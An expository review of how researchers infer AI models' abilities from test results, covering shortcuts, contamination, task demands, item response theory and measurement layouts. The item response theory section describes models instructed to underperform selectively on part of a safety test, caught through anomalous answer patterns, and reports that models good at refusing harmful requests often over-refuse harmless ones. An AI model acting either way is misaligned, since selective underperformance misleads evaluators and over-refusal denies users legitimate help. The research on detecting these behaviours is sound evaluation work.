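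McCoy and colleagues suspected that the models were using shortcuts. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", and a model could get this right by saying yes whenever the second sentence contains only words from the first. The same rule gives the wrong answer when the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge". In the training data, 2,158 examples fitted the rule and 261 contradicted it, so a model that always followed it would be right in 89% of these cases.

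They wrote 30,000 new sentence pairs for which this shortcut and two related ones gave the right answer only half the time. All four models were almost perfect when the shortcuts worked, but when they failed, accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT was wrong on every pair that only swapped who did what to whom, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

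The 95 online workers who tried some of the pairs scored only 76%, so the new test was hard for people too. But they did about equally well when the correct answer was yes (75%) and when it was no (77%), so they were not following the shortcuts. After McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 similar examples to the training data, most of the models did very well on the new test. The original training data had done little to teach them anything better than the shortcuts.

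A model can also succeed because it saw the test in training, a problem called contamination that Binz and Schulz had with GPT-3. Ivanova (2023), in *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology*, shows how contamination and shortcuts together ruined a well-designed test. In the Winograd Schema Challenge of 2012, the model reads a sentence such as "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too small" and must say what is too small. Changing "small" to "large" changes the answer, so the test seemed to require knowledge of how objects fit together.

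The Winograd Schema Challenge's designers warned against questions like "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", which a model can solve by associating racecars with speed. By 2020 language models were right more than 90% of the time, but researchers found that over 10% of the original questions could be solved through simple associations like this. Another group removed the part of each sentence needed to work out the answer, and the models still did better than chance.

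The original Winograd Schema Challenge had fewer than 300 questions, and all of them are now online. Ivanova warns that replacing "trophy" with "prize" in one of them may not help, because a model can associate the new sentence with the old one. Paid online workers wrote thousands of new questions for a successor test called WinoGrande, but some had spelling mistakes or relied on doubtful assumptions, such as that someone good at maths must be a professor.

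### Failure despite the ability

When a small child fails a test, developmental psychologists ask whether the test made demands unrelated to the ability, such as remembering a long question. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) looked for the same effect in 13 base models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They tested each ability in two ways, one of which made fewer of these demands.

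For grammar, the more demanding method was to show a model a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence and ask it to reply 1 or 2 to say which was better. The less demanding method was to compare the probabilities the model gave the two sentences, without asking it anything. For analogies and trick questions, Hu and Frank compared having models write an answer with having them choose between fixed options. They also tested how well models predicted the last word of a passage, with and without an explicit request for a prediction.

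The less demanding method generally gave better results, and the gap was larger for smaller models. This pattern was statistically significant for all of the four abilities except the trick questions. When asked directly about grammar, some small models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten stages of its training, and it showed its abilities earlier under the less demanding method. If a model seems to acquire an ability suddenly at a certain size, part of the reason may be that it has become able to handle the way the question is asked.

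Reducing a test's side demands is different from making it easier. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder without changing what it measures, while turning the sums into stories adds a demand on reading. For base models, the side demand is often just the format. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that couldn't answer a false-belief test in the required format but may still show an understanding of false beliefs in the probabilities it gives to the possible answers.

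A model can also fail because it is doing a different task. In the n-back test, a common measure of working memory, a person sees letters one at a time and says whether each matches the letter *n* steps earlier. Researchers had found that GPT-3.5 got much worse as *n* rose from 1 to 3, and concluded that it had a working memory capacity of about three items, similar to people's. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, repeated the test with eight models. Each model had to name the earlier letter it was comparing with the current one, which showed what it had retrieved. The table gives the share of correct retrievals for four of them.

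| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 51% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 57% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 99% | 93% |

On the 2-back test, Qwen did the 1-back task almost perfectly instead, naming the letter one step back. Gemma started correctly but drifted towards the 1-back task about halfway through. Hu and Lewis observe that if a person made such systematic errors, we would conclude that they had misunderstood the instructions.

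This is less certain for Gemma, because a person whose memory is overloaded might also end up doing an easier version of the task. The evidence for Qwen is stronger because its task put hardly any load on memory. Hu and Lewis gave it sequences of only four letters, which remained in view, and corrected each mistake, but in ten attempts it never got two in a row right.

Llama, which did understand the task, continued up to 10-back. After demonstrations of all the easier versions, it correctly judged whether a letter matched 85% of the time. Always answering "different" would score 67%, because only 8 of the 24 letters in each sequence matched. Llama also retrieved the right letter 72% of the time, which is better evidence of its ability.

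### Nested grammar and matched conditions

The conditions of a test can reverse the result of a human comparison. In the sentence "The keys that the man beside the cabinets carries are rusty", the verb "carries" has to agree with "man", although "cabinets" is nearer, and "are" has to agree with "keys", eight words earlier. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a study in which Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested people and language models on difficult sentences with this kind of nesting. People did better, which suggested that the models had not learned nested grammatical structure.

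Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people and the models had been tested differently. The people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences, with no indication of the task. When Lampinen gave the models a prompt with a few worked examples, meant to match the people's training, they did as well as people or better. They also handled sentences with deeper nesting than the human participants had seen, though there was no direct human comparison for those sentences.

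The models probably already had most of what they needed, and the examples indicated which part of it to use. A handful of examples seems too few to have taught them the grammar, and the people had received training as well.

### Identical or suitable conditions

Lampinen's study made the conditions for people and machines more alike, but in some of Firestone's examples researchers had to make them different. Evelina Leivada and colleagues argued in 2024 that researchers should test people and models in identical ways. Others, including Jennifer Hu's group, think the method should suit each kind of test-taker.

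The two sides had already disagreed about grammar. Leivada, Vittoria Dentella and Fritz Günther had asked three language models to judge whether sentences were grammatical, and reported low accuracy, unstable answers and a tendency to say yes. Hu's group rewrote the materials as pairs of sentences and compared the probabilities that models assigned to the sentences in each pair. According to Hu and Frank, this revealed knowledge that the direct questions had missed.

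There is a good case for testing people and models with the same method. Researchers can read the probability of a sentence from a model but not from a person, so if they read probabilities from the model and ask people questions, they are comparing two different measurements. The probabilities may also reflect knowledge that the model cannot use to answer questions.

The argument for suiting the method to the subject is that the same procedure may affect subjects differently. Firestone points out that psychologists reward adults with money, children with stickers and rats with water, and that giving them all dollars would not make the experiment fairer. Hu and Lewis found something similar with the n-back test. When they replaced a full demonstration with a few short practice rounds with feedback, to imitate what human volunteers get, Llama's share of correct retrievals on the 3-back test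 fell from 93% to 62%.

Ivanova recommends testing people and models under the same conditions by default. If people need instructions, the model should get them, and if people do well without practice, a model with human-level performance should too. Researchers who depart from this should justify it and say so prominently. That seems right as a rule for reporting, but which method to prefer depends on the claim. If a company wants to know whether its assistant can correct customers' grammar, only the assistant's answers matter, not the probabilities. If a linguist wants to know whether a network can learn grammar from text alone, the probabilities are probably better evidence. When researchers can use both methods, the gap between the results is worth reporting too.

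### Anthropocentric bias

Millière and Rathkopf think that AI researchers apply the distinction between performance and competence mostly to models' successes. Researchers are quick to doubt that a success shows competence, often from a reasonable wish to resist hype, but they take a failure as evidence that the model lacks competence. Millière and Rathkopf call this an anthropocentric bias and distinguish two forms of it.

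Auxiliary oversight is the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of ability. Besides side demands, Millière and Rathkopf discuss limits on computation and interference as other possible causes of failure. One experimental model can repeat its internal processing a variable number of times before it answers. When it had to fill the gap in a sentence about putting glow sticks into jars, where the writer "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big", it favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. Interference can occur in small networks trained on a kind of clock arithmetic. They can develop a general method while memorised answers still get in its way, so their scores improve only once the memorised answers fade.

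This way of thinking carries a risk, because an evaluator who can always blame a side demand will never find that a model lacks an ability. A dispute about analogies shows the difficulty. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then gave models similar puzzles with the alphabet in a scrambled order, and their performance dropped. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which language models do badly without a tool such as code execution.

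Settling this argument takes an experiment, because describing the task isn't enough. The evaluator has to remove the suspected demand, keep the need for the ability, and see whether the score recovers. Here that means giving the model a reliable way to count. If it then solves the puzzles, counting was the problem. If it still fails, counting can't explain the failure, just as a chimpanzee's vocal tract couldn't explain a failure to learn sign language. Millière and Rathkopf also recommend looking inside the network for the cause of a failure, which they consider the most direct method.

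Their other form of bias, mechanistic chauvinism, is the assumption that a method unlike ours cannot be real competence. A model with a general procedure for addition can add, even if no person adds that way, whereas a model that had memorised a huge table of sums could not, because it would fail on any sum outside the table. They think human abilities are a sensible place to start looking, but that other systems don't have to match them to be competent.

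Comparisons can also go wrong when researchers misjudge human performance. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the term "anthropofabulation" for judging animals or machines against an inflated picture of people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that critics who carefully scrutinise AI performance give little attention to how they select and score the human equivalent. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of a researcher who expects near-perfect grammar from a model but excuses people's mistakes as slips. The online workers who scored 76% on McCoy and colleagues' sentences would not meet that standard.

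### Checks an evaluator can run

Researchers who study animals developed their controls partly in response to cases like Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that tapped out the answers to sums with its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask the horse questions whose answers they did not know, and it failed. It had been reacting to small, unconscious movements that questioners made when it reached the right number. A horse that could read people would normally give the same answers as one that could do arithmetic, so Pfungst needed a test that only the second would pass. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* lists several groups, including Voudouris and colleagues, who want AI evaluators to adopt the methods of animal research.

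The most basic check for contamination is to give a language model new questions. A lower score on them suggests that the model saw the old ones in training, but the new questions may be harder, so people should answer both sets too. If people score 80% on both sets, while a model scores 90% on the old one and 60% on the new one, memorisation explains the model's drop more easily than difficulty does. Ivanova advises against relying on questions written by an AI unless somebody checks them carefully, since they may resemble the AI's training text.

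Evaluators should also vary the wording. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for running psychology experiments on models that emphasizes collecting responses robustly, and uses it to repeat five classic experiments. Wang and colleagues note that reversing the order of questions in a personality questionnaire, which people would hardly notice, can substantially change a model's responses. If a model scores anywhere from 50% to 90% depending on the wording, a score from a single prompt largely reflects that prompt, so the evaluator should report the whole range.

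Control conditions are the closest equivalent of Pfungst's test. The evaluator removes something a test-taker needs to use the ability, as in the Winograd sentences with the crucial part missing. A model that still does better than chance must be getting some of its answers another way. Wei Liu and Nai Ding later tried a similar control on Centaur by changing its instructions. Investigating failures takes the opposite kind of control, which keeps the format and instructions but requires very little of the ability. For example, a model that fails a memory test with only four letters has a problem with something other than memory.

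Finally, an evaluator should use several tasks for each construct. Ivanova finds it more plausible that a model can reason logically if it does well on 20 varied logic tests than if it does well on one. If a shortcut had an independent one-in-five chance of working on each of four tasks, it would have a 1-in-625 chance of working on all of them. The chances are not independent if the tasks share a format or a source, so four multiple-choice tests from one website add much less evidence than this calculation implies. Failures are also more convincing when they recur across tasks with different side demands.

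When a company keeps its model closed, outsiders can't search the training data for the test or make sure that developers haven't trained the model on it, and the company may change or withdraw the model before anyone can repeat the experiment. Ivanova therefore suggests that basic research on the cognitive abilities of AI should prioritize open models. Evaluators still have practical reasons to test closed models, which are often the most capable and widely used, and she asks them to record the test date in case the company updates the model.

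## How can an ability be inferred from successes and failures?

When a task requires several abilities, a failure doesn't show which one was missing. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an AI agent in a simulated room that sees a reward roll behind one of three walls. To get it, the agent must understand that the reward still exists when out of sight (object permanence), remember which wall it went behind, and find its way over a ramp and round the wall.

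A single failure is weak evidence about which ability an agent lacks. Suppose the agent has an even chance of having each of three abilities: object permanence, memory and navigation. It succeeds at a task 90% of the time if it has every ability the task needs, and 10% of the time otherwise. If it fails a task that needs all three, the probability that it lacks any particular one rises only from 50% to 56%. If it then passes one task that needs only navigation and another that needs navigation and memory, the probability that it lacks object permanence rises to 82%, while the probability falls to 18% for memory and 4% for navigation. Burden and colleagues call this kind of reasoning triangulation.

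Inferring an ability from successes and failures depends on assumptions about how abilities produce successes, and every scoring method relies on some. An average score requires the fewest assumptions about the task. Item response theory adds the difficulty of each question, and a measurement layout adds a full account of what each task demands.

### The average score

Most benchmarks report the share of questions a system gets right. The justification comes from classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century and divides an observed score into two parts:

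observed score = true score + error

The errors average zero and are unrelated to ability. A student may be tired during an exam or make lucky guesses, but over many equivalent exams these errors cancel out, and the average score approaches the true score. Every question counts equally.

The true score still depends on the test. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares it to a high jumper's record. We can't predict an athlete's next jump from the fact that she cleared 85% of her attempts unless we know how high the bars were. But if we know that the highest bar she can clear is two metres, we can predict that she will fail at three.

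The assumption about errors is also doubtful for language models, according to the position paper by Jo and Wilson (2026), *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*. They gave seven small language models eight sets of questions in their original wording and in 20 variations. A model's accuracy on the original wording differed from its average over the variations by up to 15 percentage points, in either direction. On questions about causation, one Qwen model beat a larger one with the original wording but lost on average over the variations. Adding more questions may not cancel such errors, because the same people usually write all the questions in a benchmark, in a similar style.

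### Item response theory

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, estimates the properties of each question along with the ability of each test-taker. In its most common form, the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = logistic(*a*(θ − *b*))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. With a discrimination of 1, the chance is 73% if ability is one unit above the difficulty and 27% if it is one unit below. With a discrimination of 3, the chances are 95% and 5%.

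Researchers start with a grid of right and wrong answers, with a row for each test-taker and a column for each question. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the grid most probable, so nobody has to decide in advance which questions are hard. Two models that get 80% of the same questions right can still have different estimated abilities, because mistakes on highly discriminating questions count for more. Difficulty affects the comparison when the models answer different questions.

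Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied the method to 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks, treating the safe response to each question as the correct one. After estimating the questions' properties, they could test a new model with few questions by repeatedly choosing the most informative one for it, usually one it had about an even chance of answering safely. On several of the benchmarks, about ten questions were enough to estimate a model's full score, which cut the testing needed by 97% to 99%.

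Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also detected suspicious patterns of answers. A model that fails easy questions and passes hard ones may have an ordinary average score, but its pattern of answers is improbable at any level of ability. They instructed some models to behave with unusual caution on only part of the test, and caught at least 80% of them, while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary models.

Describing the models' safety took more than one ability. A single ability accounted for 47% of the differences between them, while three accounted for 77%. Models that were good at refusing harmful requests tended to be bad at answering harmless requests that looked harmful.

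### Why the scale depends on who takes the test

The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so the ability scale has no natural zero. Researchers commonly set the average ability of the test-takers to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. Suppose a model has an ability of 0, and the researchers then add an equal number of newer models that are two units better on average and equally varied. If they reset the scale using all the models, the old model's ability drops to about −0.7, although it answers every question as before.

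This shift is easy to correct because the difficulties move too, and researchers can align the old and new scales using questions that both groups answered. It is harder to correct for a change in which questions test-takers find difficult. For example, counting lists of 29 letters is hard for GPT-4 but would be easy for a model that could run a short program, so the estimated difficulty of the task depends on how many such models are in the sample. School-leavers change little from one year to the next, but AI systems change within months. Burden and colleagues regard this as a serious problem for using item response theory on AI.

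It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *RIDE* (2025) estimated the difficulty of 2,000 questions from the answers of 35 language models, then repeated the estimate after adding either two weaker models or five of mixed strength. The order of difficulty hardly changed. But adding five models to 35 can't change the estimates much, and the added models were also language models, so a new kind of system would be a tougher test.

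Small samples of models give unreliable estimates of how well a question discriminates, even when the population stays the same. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues randomly split their models into two halves and used one half to pick the 25 most discriminating questions. In the other half, those questions kept only 28% of their discrimination on one benchmark and 38% on another. Adding statistical assumptions that limit extreme estimates raised these figures to 68% and 76%. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that estimates from tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those from human exams, which can draw on thousands of test-takers.

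### Measurement layouts

Burden and colleagues do not need a population of test-takers because they measure difficulty from the task itself. A reward four metres away is harder to reach than one two metres away, whoever is looking for it. Their measurement layout is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect quantities that affect one another and a formula for each arrow specifies how.

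Some quantities in the model are known features of the task, such as the distance to the reward. The evaluator has to estimate the rest, which describe the agent. They include its abilities, its biases (such as a tendency to turn right) and a noise level for successes and failures that nothing else explains. In the simplest formula, the chance of meeting a demand is logistic(ability − demand), so an ability has the same units as the demand. An agent with a navigation ability of 20 metres reaches a reward 20 metres away half the time, if nothing else affects the outcome.

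To estimate an agent's profile, the evaluator starts with a wide range of possible values for each ability, then applies Bayes' rule to the agent's successes and failures. A program draws many candidate profiles, favoring those that better fit the results. Their average is the estimate, and their spread shows how uncertain it is. The evaluator does this separately for each agent, and can then run the network from abilities to results to predict the agent's success on a new task.

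Suppose an agent has a navigation ability of 4 and a visual ability of 1, and faces a task with a navigation demand of 3 and a visual demand of 2. Its chance of navigating successfully is logistic(1), or 0.73, and its chance of seeing the reward is logistic(−1), or 0.27. It needs to do both, so we multiply the two probabilities and predict success in about 20% of trials.

A second agent with a navigation ability of 2 and a visual ability of 3 has the same 20% chance, for the opposite reason. Changing one demand at a time tells them apart:

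| Task (navigation demand, visual demand) | Agent with navigation 4, vision 1 | Agent with navigation 2, vision 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Far, small reward (3, 2) | 20% | 20% |
| Far, large reward (3, 0) | 53% | 26% |
| Near, small reward (1, 2) | 26% | 53% |
| Average | 33% | 33% |

The two agents have the same average score, but the first improves most when the reward is larger, which suggests poor vision, while the second improves most when the reward is nearer, which suggests poor navigation.

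### When one ability can make up for another

Multiplying the two chances expresses a claim about the task: good navigation is useless to an agent that can't see where it is going. Other abilities can substitute for one another. People with a poor memory for appointments can plan carefully instead, as Prunty and colleagues point out. The choice of rule makes a large difference to the prediction. For the agent with navigation 4 and vision 1, on the far, small reward:

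| How the abilities combine | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| The task needs both, so the chances multiply | 20% |
| The weaker ability alone decides | 27% |
| Strength in one offsets weakness in the other, so the gaps between ability and demand average out | 50% |
| Either ability is enough on its own | 80% |

An evaluator who picks the wrong rule for how abilities combine will draw the wrong conclusions from real results. A 20% success rate means that the agent is probably poor at both abilities if either one would do, but one weak ability is enough to explain that rate if the task needs both.

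Prunty and colleagues use a formula with an adjustable setting that ranges from averaging the gaps to counting only the weakest ability. They tried five settings on 20 simulated agents and chose an intermediate one because it gave the best compromise in recovering the abilities they had given the agents. With no other adjustment, this setting predicts 39% in the example above. They acknowledge that the test doesn't show that real tasks work this way, because they used the same formula to generate the simulated answers.

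### Sixty-eight agents in an arena

Burden and colleagues first tried their method on the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which agents searched for rewards in a simulated arena. They used the results of 68 entrants on 69 of the simpler tasks, and knew nothing about the entrants' designs. Their measurement layout included the reward's size, its distance, and whether it lay to the left, to the right or behind the agent. They counted a reward directly behind the agent as 50% farther away.

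Agents with similar scores had different estimated abilities. One agent that solved 36% of the tasks had a navigation ability of 0.25 on a scale up to 5.3, and a visual ability of 1.07 on a scale up to 1.9. Another solved 39% but had a navigation ability of 1.65 and a visual ability of 0.31.

To check the profiles, Burden and colleagues set aside a random fifth of the tasks, estimated each agent's profile from the rest, and predicted its results on the tasks they had set aside. They did this 15 times. For agents that solved between 20% and 70% of the tasks, predictions based on the layout were more accurate than predictions based on the agent's average score. When an agent nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, its results vary too little for the layout to explain much.

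But 69 tasks don't determine a profile very precisely. Before seeing any results, Burden and colleagues treated every navigation ability from 0 to 5.3 as equally likely, which gives a standard deviation of 1.53. Juohmaru, an agent that solved 54% of the tasks, behaved much as expected from the layout, failing more often on small and distant rewards. Even so, the standard deviation of its estimated navigation ability fell by less than a third, to 1.08. The tasks revealed even less about its preference for left or right, for which the standard deviation fell only from 1 to 0.85.

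### Thirty agents with known abilities

Nobody knew the competition entrants' true abilities, so the estimates could be checked only by how well they predicted performance. Burden and colleagues therefore split into two teams for a second study. Team A invented 30 agents and generated their results on 2,188 tasks from a battery designed to test object permanence. Team B, which hadn't seen the agents' designs, built a layout and tried to infer each agent's abilities.

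The battery adapts experiments on apes and chicks. In one task, a reward drops out of sight and the agent must choose between several ramps, with no chance to go back. In another, the lights go out while the reward rolls behind a wall. Many control tasks keep the reward visible, so they test only abilities other than tracking a hidden reward. Team B's layout included seven abilities: object permanence, memory, vision, and crossing flat ground, ramps, platforms and lava. It also allowed for a left-right bias and noise.

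Team B described about 75% of the agents correctly. It did especially well with agents that had object permanence and one specific weakness, such as poor eyesight or trouble with lava. Thirteen agents depended only on features in the layout, and for these the typical error in estimating object permanence was 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across all 30 agents it was 0.28, barely better than the 0.29 that would result from always guessing the midpoint if true abilities were spread evenly across the scale.

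The layout predicted performance on new tasks better than the agent's average score did for 21 of the 30 agents, equally well for four and worse for five. This isn't strong support for the profiles, as Agent 23 shows. That agent could find hidden rewards when it had to choose between cups or ramps, but failed every other kind of object-permanence task. Team B's layout didn't include the kind of task, but it did include platforms, which were present in every object-permanence task except the ones the agent could do. So Team B concluded that the agent had weak object permanence and trouble with platforms.

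That explanation was partly wrong, but the predictions were almost perfect. The average squared error of the predicted probabilities, where 0 is perfect, was 0.012 for predictions based on the layout. It was 0.250 for predictions based on the agent's average, the same as always predicting 50%. In this battery, an agent that avoids platforms and an agent that recognises one kind of task would get the same results. Only a new task, such as a cup task with a platform in it, could separate the two explanations.

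Team B also missed the two agents that Team A called fraudsters. These agents had no object permanence and went to where they had last seen the reward. This strategy works on nearly all the tasks but fails on some of those in which the lights go out. Only 36 tasks tested object permanence that way, compared with 359 cup tasks, so the failures that revealed its absence counted for little among so many successes. A careful evaluator would have looked at those 36 tasks separately, as Pfungst did with the questions that would expose Clever Hans.

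### Making the theory explicit

Jo and Wilson argue that researchers choose a theory of capability whenever they report a score, usually without stating it. Reporting an average, for example, means adopting classical test theory. They also describe item response theory and models from education that treat ability as a list of separate skills. To answer 3 + 4 − 1, a pupil needs both addition and subtraction. A pupil who has both skills may still slip, and a pupil who lacks one may guess correctly. A more elaborate version arranges the skills in a network, so that mastering one can depend on mastering another.

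One study applied four theories to the same answers from seven small models. Average scores and item response theory mostly put the models in the same order, but equal accuracy on two tasks could correspond to different estimated abilities. One Qwen model was as accurate at spotting sarcasm as at deciding whether any of five words belonged to a category. Its estimated ability was lower for sarcasm because the questions in the other task were harder.

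The assumed structure of skills had a larger effect. The models did badly on a task that asked which film was most similar to several others. In the simpler list of skills, poor results on this task could lower only a model's estimated social reasoning. In the network, Jo and Wilson added world knowledge, which the task also needed, so the poor results partly lowered that estimate instead. The models' estimated social reasoning rose markedly, although their answers had not changed.

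Jo and Wilson chose both structures for demonstration, and the experiment can't show which is right. It shows that a claim such as "this model is poor at social reasoning" can depend on a diagram the evaluator drew. Jo and Wilson recommend that evaluators state what a higher score means, what skills the tasks share and which sources of variation they treat as noise, and check whether their conclusions hold under a different theory.

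One objection is that developers use benchmarks as rough guides while they work, and a simple average is good enough if it goes up when the product improves. Jo and Wilson accept that rough guides are legitimate, but worry that people later use the same scores as evidence of progress or safety. The objection is convincing for an engineer comparing this week's version with last week's on the same test, but a simple average doesn't identify which ability improved.

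### The cost of specifying the task

Before estimating anything with a measurement layout, the evaluator has to list the task's demands, decide which abilities meet them and how those abilities combine, and find tasks in which the demands vary separately. This takes expert knowledge of the task, although a layout, unlike a cognitive model, does not have to specify the steps by which an agent meets each demand.

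Experts can get the list of demands wrong. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, used layouts to study entries to the Melting Pot contest, in which groups of AI agents face situations that call for cooperation or competition. The contest's organisers had labelled 51 scenarios with 16 demands, such as reciprocity and forgiveness. Some demands occurred in exactly the same scenarios, so no result could separate their effects. Others were associated with higher scores, although a demand should lower them. The researchers kept only seven of the 16 demands, and they dropped entries whose scores the layout predicted poorly.

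Their profiles still showed that the highest-scoring entries did especially well when a scenario made none of these demands. According to the organisers, the winner used a strategy written by hand for particular environments. An average score would have suggested that the winner was the best at cooperating.

For language tasks, demands are harder to measure than distance or size. Prunty and colleagues had two language models rate how much of each ability 19,535 benchmark questions demanded, on a scale of 0 to 5. The method came from ADeLe, the framework in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). Questions that demanded a lot of one ability tended to demand a lot of others, so the researchers had to merge 16 abilities into eight. Every question required language ability, but 97% required it only at level 1 or 2, so these questions give little information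 about how well a system handles difficult language.

In their simulations, the estimated pattern of strengths and weaknesses had a correlation of 0.92 with the true pattern. The overall level of ability was almost impossible to recover (0.12) when each agent had its own baseline chance of success, because raising every ability while lowering the baseline gives the same predictions. When all the agents shared a baseline, the correlation rose to 0.98. An evaluator can therefore profile one system on its own, but ranking it against others requires assuming that they all share a baseline.

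If prediction is the only aim, the expert's work may not be worthwhile. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) found that layouts predicted agents' scores about as well as a simple linear regression, and worse than XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method. Regression and XGBoost need labels for the tasks, but no theory of how the abilities combine. A developer who wants to know why an agent fails, and what to fix, has more reason to build a layout. But as Agent 23 shows, a layout can predict nearly every result and still point to the wrong weakness.

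## Can an ability profile predict success on new tasks?

Building a measurement layout requires someone who knows the task well, and no evaluator can build one for every question in a benchmark that ranges from chemistry to law. ADeLe, the framework Prunty and colleagues took their ratings from, instead uses general written scales and a language model that applies them. Lexin Zhou and colleagues described it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (*Nature*, April 2026). They wanted to profile a model from its own results alone, then predict whether it would answer a particular new question correctly. Item response theory in its usual form can't do this because it can't estimate a question's difficulty until many models have tried it.

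### Rating what a question demands

Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics for rating what a question demands. Each covers one kind of demand, on a scale from 0 (none) to 5 (the highest level).

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Thinking (11) | Attention; comprehension; expression; forming concepts; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; modelling other minds; logical, quantitative and spatial reasoning |
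| Knowledge (5) | Applied, formal, natural and social sciences; everyday knowledge |
| Other sources of difficulty (2) | Atypicality; volume |

Volume and atypicality measure sources of difficulty that have little to do with ability. Ten easy additions marked as one question are harder to get right than a single addition because there are more chances to make a mistake, though the arithmetic is no more advanced. Volume accounts for this by rating how long a competent person would need. Atypicality rates how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books, tests or websites, which gives a rough indication of contamination. A nineteenth rating, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, such as 75% for a question with four options.

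Each rubric describes every level and gives three sample questions for it. In one well-known puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Zhou and colleagues defined the levels by human performance. A question is at level 3 if a sample of 1,000 people would be more than 95% likely to include someone who gets it right, and the sample is ten times larger for each further level. Raters assign levels from the written descriptions, without testing anyone.

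GPT-4o produced nearly 290,000 ratings of 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample of questions and then agreed on consensus ratings. Agreement averaged 0.83 among the five people and 0.86 between GPT-4o and their consensus, on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.7 is the usual threshold for good agreement.

### From ratings to a profile

Zhou and colleagues gave the questions to 15 language models in three families, from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The models' overall scores ranged from 10% to 84%. For each model and each scale, they compared the success rate with the level demanded. A question at level 3 for natural science is a poor test of that ability if it also needs level 5 logic, because the model may fail on the logic. At each level they therefore kept only the questions on which no other demand was higher. For Llama 3.1 405B, the largest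 Meta model they tested, this left 3,785 questions for natural science.

A model's ability is the question level at which a falling S-shaped curve fitted to its results crosses 50%. Llama's ability in natural science was 4.3, and it answered 62% of the 3,785 questions correctly. That score would fall below 40% if the test included 500 copies of every level 5 question, but the ability would still be 4.3.

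The 18 abilities make up the model's profile. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models trained to write out their reasoning were better at logic, mathematics, identifying relevant information and modelling other minds, although only about 300 questions tested the last of these.

The profiles are least reliable for the strongest models. The battery has few questions at level 5, and the best models got many of those right, so their abilities lie above the range the questions cover. To make the fitted success curves fall at higher levels, Zhou and colleagues added an artificial point at level 20, where they assumed that every model fails, and gave it half the total weight in the fit. An estimated ability of 6 or 7 therefore depends considerably on that assumption. The problem would be worse for today's leading systems, which are far ahead of all 15 models.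 Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10.

### Predicting a single answer

Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model with four abilities at levels (1, 2, 4, 2) and a question that demands levels (0, 4, 1, 0). They predict failure because the model's second ability is two levels below what the question requires. This comparison also explains the failure and implies that the model would do better on a version of the question that required less of the second ability.

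As with measurement layouts, turning this comparison into a probability requires a rule for combining abilities. Zhou and colleagues' simplest formula uses the logistic function to convert each gap between ability and demand into a chance of success, then takes a type of average of the chances. In the example, gaps of 1, −2, 3 and 2 give chances of 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. An ordinary average of these chances is 67%. The version that worked best in their tests gives low values more influence and yields 57%, leaving aside a term for guessing. Both versions make success more likely than failure on a question the model is supposed to fail, because the three abilities that exceed their demands make up for the one that falls short. If only the ability that falls short counted, the prediction would be 12%.

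Zhou and colleagues did not use the profile for their main results. For each model, they trained a random forest to predict success, using each question's 19 demand ratings and whether the model had answered it correctly. A random forest is a large collection of decision trees whose predictions are combined. It can learn which combinations of demands lead a model to fail without anyone specifying a rule.

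They tested the predictor on unseen questions from familiar tasks, then on tasks left out of its training, and finally on entire benchmarks left out of its training. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that the predictor gave a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The figures below are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the better ones.

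| What the predictor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
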